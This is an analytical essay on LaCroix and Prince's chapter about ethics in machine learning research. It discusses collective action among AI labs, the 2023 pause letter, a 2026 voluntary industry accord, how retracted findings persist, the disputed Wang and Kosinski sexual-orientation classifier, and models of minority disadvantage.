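In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe the problem as one between companies. A responsible company tests its systems, studies their likely social effects, and delays or abandons those that fail. This takes money and time, and a company that takes longer may lose the advantages of being first. They call this a collective action problem provided that companies would themselves prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society, and they believe many would. The chapter's argument needs this condition but leaves it out. Without it, a company that neither cares about a harm nor suffers from it faces no dilemma.

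Markets, liability law and regulation usually give companies incentives to make their products safe. Customers will pay less for a product they know to be unsafe, but few can judge whether a complex machine learning system is safe. Markets also give companies too little reason to protect people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes or citizens whose government uses facial recognition to suppress political speech. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition partly because a company that builds in safeguards may not recover their cost.

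Such incentives would change the calculation above. If each defector in the group of twenty had to pay a fine of 0.02 and half the population cooperated, a cooperator would expect to gain 0.088 and avoid the fine. Together these are worth 0.108, slightly more than the 0.1 cost of cooperating. A fine above 0.1 would make cooperating the better choice whatever anyone else did. LaCroix and Mohseni mention penalties and rewards but leave them out of their model.

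Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies to cooperate. Trust between companies corresponds roughly to x, the expected share of cooperators, and large shared gains and large shared losses both correspond to rm. The other two conditions, that a company loses little if it cooperates alone and gains little by exploiting others' cooperation, have no good counterpart in the model. In the model a cooperator loses c whatever the rest do, whereas a company that delays a product alone may lose its market to a rival. The model therefore probably understates how hard it is for competitors to cooperate. Askell and colleagues admit, however, that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They present their analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios".

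### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. In an exercise, LaCroix and Prince ask readers to relate the letter to the view of AI ethics as a collective action problem.

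The view explains why a lab that wanted a pause might still refuse to pause alone. But the letter addressed all labs, so the threshold p* was in effect 1, and no lab could free-ride because its own refusal would end the pause. If there are five labs, rm is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a lab does better by pausing if it thinks each other lab is more than about 67% likely to pause. If c is 0.25, which may be more realistic for six months without a new model, the figure is 84%. Under these assumptions, the labs' main problem is that they can't be sure the others will pause, so a way to verify the pause would help them more than an appeal to conscience.

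No such pause took place, but this does not confirm the analysis, because labs would have carried on whether they distrusted their rivals or saw no need for a pause. The norm itself was also in dispute. In a reply that LaCroix and Prince recommend to readers, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future dangers and neglected the harm that companies were already doing with existing systems. By their standards, a lab could have paused for six months without changing anything important.

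### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's official term for AI. The one-page pact sets out four layers of checks on the companies, with a role for outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it is soft law of the kind that LaCroix and Mohseni study.

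Judged by the lessons LaCroix and Mohseni draw, the pact has good prospects, because it involves only six companies, they joined voluntarily, and an auditor costs far less than a six-month pause. But LaCroix and Mohseni assume that everyone who promises to cooperate does so, and the main doubt about a voluntary pact between rivals is whether they will keep their promises.

The administration and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that date, partly to ensure that models do not access outside systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum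 standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "will aim" to have had an independent board committee review their compliance.

The dates should make it easier to tell cooperators from defectors. If the companies disclose their auditors, rivals can see who has hired one, but not how much the auditor is allowed to examine. Reuters mentions no penalty for missing a date and no minimum number of companies that must comply for the accord to count as a success. Without a minimum, a company cannot tell whether its own compliance would decide the outcome.

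The accord does contain something like the model's shared loss. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which keeps a tougher federal regime possible. If self-regulation fails, all six companies might face strict rules, including those that kept their word. But the threat works only if the companies believe it, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. If the companies estimated rm at 0.05, none would accept a cost of 0.1, even if it were certain to be decisive. A law that fined each company for its own failures would not depend on what the companies believed about one another.

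## What the chapter asks researchers to do

LaCroix and Prince give researchers a good deal of advice, although they open their chapter by saying that they do not aim "to provide advice on being more ethical" and only want to start conversations. They want researchers to communicate responsibly, which means not overstating what machine learning systems can do, avoiding misleading anthropomorphism and remembering that others may misapply their techniques. They also want researchers to encourage diversity. Institutions can do this through equity, inclusion and accessibility initiatives, research projects can involve the communities they affect, and individuals can learn more about social, political and moral issues. Finally, they ask researchers to reflect on the moral and social side of their own work, which might involve working with the people a new technology is most likely to affect and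 reading outside their discipline.

They close with four points:

1. Research in machine learning cannot avoid ethics. Industry funds much academic work and has strong incentives to commercialise AI, so even theoretical studies may have social effects.
2. Even purely technical decisions can be value-laden.
3. Researchers should question the structures within which AI work takes place, since existing institutions may leave no room for a fair algorithm.
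4. Social and ethical problems do not necessarily require technical solutions.

Because no researcher controls every ethical issue, they ask each to mitigate possible misuse only "where they can".

### How false findings outlast their retraction

To support the advice on communication, LaCroix and Prince write that misinformation spreads faster and persists more readily than the truth in many types of social networks. One of the two works they cite for this is *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020), which describes a computer model.

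Each person in the model is neutral, believes a false finding, or knows of its retraction. At the start, one person believes the finding, one knows of the retraction, and everyone else is neutral. In each round, two people meet. A believer always convinces a neutral person. Someone who knows of the retraction always convinces a believer, but doesn't mention it to neutral people, who wouldn't care about a correction to a finding they have never heard of. In a population of 1,000, the believer can therefore convince 998 people at first, while the person who knows of the retraction can convince only one. In simulations of that size, an average of about 90% of people held the false belief at its peak, compared with 40% in a population of ten.

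If people never stop sharing what they have learned, and chains of contacts connect everyone, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. But if people share news only for a limited time, some believers never hear of the retraction and stay wrong, even though nobody in the model is biased or stubborn.

LaCroix and colleagues assume that findings and retractions spread differently, and they find that false beliefs persist in their model. A true finding would spread just as fast as a false one, so the model supports the lesson that an exaggeration is hard to take back, but not the broader claim that misinformation spreads faster than truth. They also find that a retraction works better when it comes from the source of the original claim, because it can follow the same paths. They add that the model suits beliefs people adopt without much reflection, so it probably fits headlines about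 AI better than disputes among specialists.

In the model, a late retraction can work better than a prompt one, because by then more people have heard the claim and find the correction relevant. Memon, West and O'Connor (2026) test a related prediction in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* They matched 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted papers and compared citations over the next five years. Highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction than little-known ones. They also tended to lose a larger percentage, but among papers with any earlier citations, only the difference between the least and most cited groups was statistically significant. The data fit the model but do not test whether falsehood spreads faster than truth, and Memon and colleagues say the models alone are not enough to support policy proposals. If the pattern holds, exaggerations in obscure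 papers need the most active correction.

The chapter warns against anthropomorphism because people tend to read meaning into strings of symbols, a habit known as the ELIZA effect. LaCroix and Prince argue that this habit gives users a false sense of security with chatbots and makes them easier targets for romance scams and similar fraud.

### Wang and Kosinski's classifier

Prince and LaCroix's main example of bad communication is a model that purported to infer sexual orientation from faces. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski took photographs of white Americans from a dating website, along with the orientation each person had stated there. They used a face-recognition network that other researchers had trained to turn each face into a list of numbers, then trained a second model to predict orientation from those numbers. They also asked people to judge the photographs. John Leuner, a master's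 student at the University of Pretoria, later repeated part of the work with 20,910 new dating photographs, not limited by race or country, and described the results in *A Replication Study* (2019).

| Who or what made the prediction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 61% | 54% |
| Wang and Kosinski's network, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Wang and Kosinski's network, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
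| Leuner's network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner's model using only the shape of the face | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner's model using very blurred photographs | 63% | 72% |

Given one gay man and one straight man, the network gave the gay man the higher score 91% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Newspapers reported the 91% figure, but it is not the share of men the network classified correctly. Kosinski and Wang (2022) explain the difference in their *Author Note*, a long reply to critics, using a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. Of the top 30, 23 would be gay.

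They then confuse the two measures themselves. They concede to critics that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, which beats the network's 91%. They didn't need to concede this, because on their own figures, labelling only the top 30 men as gay would mislabel 7 straight men and miss 47 gay men, so 946 of the 1,000 labels would be right.

LaCroix and Prince make six criticisms:

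1. The training photographs showed mostly white people.
2. Gender and sexuality are fluid, which makes the modelling and validation questionable.
3. The most obvious use of such a model is to persecute people.
4. The model seems to respond to grooming, presentation and lifestyle, not to facial structure as its makers claimed.
5. Collecting "public" photographs and orientations from a dating site raises questions of privacy.
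6. The researchers presented their results in a way that was sure to make headlines.

Kosinski and Wang say they meant the study as a warning. They say they built no new tool but showed that companies and governments already have software that can expose gay people. They admit that they studied only white people who called themselves gay or straight, but reply that the result can still hold for those people. That is a fair answer to the first criticism and a partial answer to the second. They respond to the privacy criticism by pointing out that the data were public and that Stanford's review board approved the research. We can't tell from either fact whether people looking for a partner would have agreed to take part.

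The fourth criticism is the only one that evidence could settle. LaCroix and Prince take it from Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), who ask in their title *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman in the sample appeared to wear eyeshadow. According to Leuner, they also found that eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle predicted women's orientation with a score of 70%, about as well as the network did from one photograph. They suspected that even apparent differences in face shape came from the camera angle, since a photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger. Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave a score above 70% for men and 60% for women, and that the differences fit a theory about prenatal hormones.

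Leuner found no correlation between head angle and orientation, which counts against the camera explanation. His models' predictions also stayed the same when people changed their make-up, glasses or facial hair, though he tested this on portraits that the critics had taken of themselves. But blurred photographs that kept little more than the main colours of the face and its surroundings predicted orientation about as well as face shape did. He leaves open how much of this comes from anatomy and how much from grooming and lifestyle. Kosinski and Wang list a second successful replication, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), but as its title suggests, it does not support the claim about facial structure.

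LaCroix and Prince quote the title of Wang and Kosinski's (2018) paper as "Deep Neural Networks Can Detect Sexual Orientation from Faces" and add "(They cannot.)" The published title begins *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. Wang and Kosinski were therefore making a comparison, and their figures support it for the photographs they used. "They cannot" is defensible if it means that no network can read a person's orientation from the structure of the face, since nobody has shown that one can, but it is wrong if it means that networks do no better than chance with photographs people post of themselves. Elsewhere in the chapter, LaCroix and Prince cite Leuner as an example of a dubious claim, although he set out to check such a claim and largely confirmed it.

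The exaggeration matters by the standard of inductive risk that LaCroix and Prince themselves defend. A government may start using the method if it wrongly believes that it works perfectly, and a gay man in a hostile country may post photographs that put him in danger if he wrongly believes that it doesn't work at all. A careful author would have written that networks can predict orientation from dating photographs better than chance, with many errors, and that nobody knows how much the face itself contributes.

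### Diversity and standpoint

LaCroix and Prince give two theoretical reasons for encouraging diversity. The first is standpoint epistemology, which they credit to the philosopher Sandra Harding and which holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society. Someone who uses a wheelchair knows which kerbs and doors are impassable, and a team of engineers who all walk may never think to test a pedestrian detector on wheelchair users. LaCroix and Prince also cite Meredith Broussard's argument that able-bodied, white, cisgender American men develop much technology and optimise it for people like themselves. Standpoint theorists often add a stronger claim, that people in marginalised positions can come to understand some social arrangements better than those who benefit from them. LaCroix and Prince need only the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, but it is a more direct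 reason to consult wheelchair users than to hire one engineer to speak for all of them.

The second reason is a result from evolutionary game theory. LaCroix and Prince say that in homogeneous groups, or groups whose members mostly associate with people like themselves, the dominant group's conventions tend to persist. They cite O'Connor and Bruner (2017), who show in *Dynamics and Diversity in Epistemic Communities* how a minority can get less than its share of the rewards of academic work even when its members are as able as everyone else.

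A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two collaborators divide 10 units of credit. Each claims 4, 5 or 6 units, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 10. At first everyone chooses at random. A claim of 4 always succeeds, so it earns 4. A claim of 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.3 on average, and a claim of 6 earns only 2. Now suppose the minority makes up 10% of the field. Its members work with the majority in about nine of every ten collaborations, while majority members work with the minority in about one. Minority members therefore learn sooner how to deal with the other group, and they learn to claim 4. By the time majority members catch up, their minority partners are claiming 4, so they do best by claiming 6.

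The outcome depends on the size of the possible claims, however. If they are 3, 5 and 7, a claim of 5 earns the most at first, and the minority learns to ask for an equal share. Amadae and Watts (*Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, 2022) studied a more coercive kind of bargaining and found that majorities had the advantage when conflict was high. So the model shows that inequality can arise without prejudice or differences in ability, but not how often it does. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) found that a well-known result about communication among scientists also disappeared under other settings, and they argue that only robust results should guide advice for the real world.

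Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) provide some experimental support in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*. They had 112 people bargain in 14 trials, and members of the smaller groups ended up with less. This is suggestive, but a trial with about eight people is very different from a research field.

The model concerns who gets the credit, so even if it is right, it does not show that diverse teams build better AI. O'Connor and Bruner do argue, however, that unfair shares of credit may also slow a field's progress. The model also implies that hiring a few people from a minority could put them in the position where they lose out. In an interview with Nautilus, *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules that stop inequity from mattering. For example, a lab could set the order of authors' names by a rule instead of by bargaining.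 LaCroix and Prince do not mention this remedy, which follows more directly from the model than recruitment does.

More direct evidence comes from Markus and colleagues, who found that teams with social scientists or humanists took up societal questions far more often than teams of computer scientists alone. Some of the mixed teams probably formed because the question was a social one, so the difference does not show what would happen if a lab hired a sociologist.

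### An appeal without enforcement

None of these steps does much about the incentives that LaCroix and Prince blame for the problem. For example, all AI researchers lose if the public stops believing them, but a lab that follows the advice not to overstate results may lose attention to one that does not. Restraint is therefore a collective action problem too. LaCroix and Prince describe their conclusion as "an appeal to scientists", but LaCroix and Mohseni objected to moral appeals in general because they come with no enforcement. People who would not otherwise cooperate have no new reason to heed an appeal, so getting them to heed it is another collective action problem.

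They also cite an experiment that suggests such appeals are unlikely to work. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, changes decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make an ethical decision in each of 11 short stories. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

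The experiment tested whether a brief instruction changed hypothetical choices, so a semester of ethics teaching or a code with penalties might do better. A null result in 168 people also doesn't exclude a small effect. A later count by Markus and colleagues also shows no clear trend in the share of AI papers mainly about a societal issue, despite the NeurIPS impact statements. This is a crude test of the statements, since writing one could make researchers more careful without changing their subject.

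Some critics conclude that individual developers cannot bear this responsibility at all. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued this in 2019 in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. They have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish them for misconduct. AI developers have little of this. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can point to rules that bind every other doctor, but when an engineer refuses, a colleague may do the work instead.

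The best reply for LaCroix and Prince is that somebody has to build such structures. In Britain, doctors campaigned for years before Parliament set up a national medical register in 1858. Members of a profession are unlikely to ask for rules if they see nothing wrong, and a chapter in a widely read textbook may help them see the problem. LaCroix and Prince's third closing point, about questioning the structures around AI work, fits this reading. An appeal can also change what people want. In the earlier example of a group of twenty, with half the population cooperating, cooperation fell short of being worthwhile by only 0.012, so a slightly guilty conscience would have the same effect as a small fine. But this works only where incentives are already nearly right. LaCroix and Prince also do not say what professional structures researchers should demand.

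### Participation and regulation in the 2025 book

LaCroix fills some of this gap in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a textbook published by Broadview Press in 2025. In the eleventh chapter, he returns to the value-free ideal and discusses participation and regulation. The philosopher of science Rune Nyrup writes in a review of the book, *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026), that LaCroix considers democratic engagement, participatory research, design justice and regulation more promising than the technical approaches he criticises.

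The book develops an idea from the 2023 chapter. Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party acts on another's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client, and their interests or information differ. LaCroix treats value alignment, usually defined as the task of making AI systems pursue human values, as this kind of problem, with a person as the principal and an AI system as the agent. In 2023 he and Prince named two sources of trouble, badly specified objectives and a lack of information about the system. The book adds a third, that several principals or other affected people may want different things. This third source includes the disagreement between communities that LaCroix and Prince had mentioned but left outside their collective action problem. It is also why LaCroix now calls alignment a fundamentally social problem.

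Nyrup recommends the book warmly, especially for teaching computer science students, but finds that many of its original arguments are only sketches. He accepts its account of badly specified objectives but doubts its analogy about information. A lawyer knows more about their own conduct than the client does, whereas an AI system may have no access to information about its own behaviour. Nyrup warns that relying on the comparison risks "unnecessary anthropomorphism", which Prince and LaCroix told researchers to avoid in their 2023 chapter.

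In an exercise, LaCroix and Prince refer students to a critic of participation, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues against calls to "democratize" AI. They ask students to consider, among other worries, that wider participation can increase the risk of collective errors and so lead to morally bad outcomes. Participation also helps only those who get to take part. Nyrup imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. She never delegated a task to any AI system, and her exclusion is a central part of the injustice, so he doubts that LaCroix's definition captures it. A company could consult every user of its products without hearing from her. Laws on mining or imports could still protect her, even if she had no say in how the products were designed.
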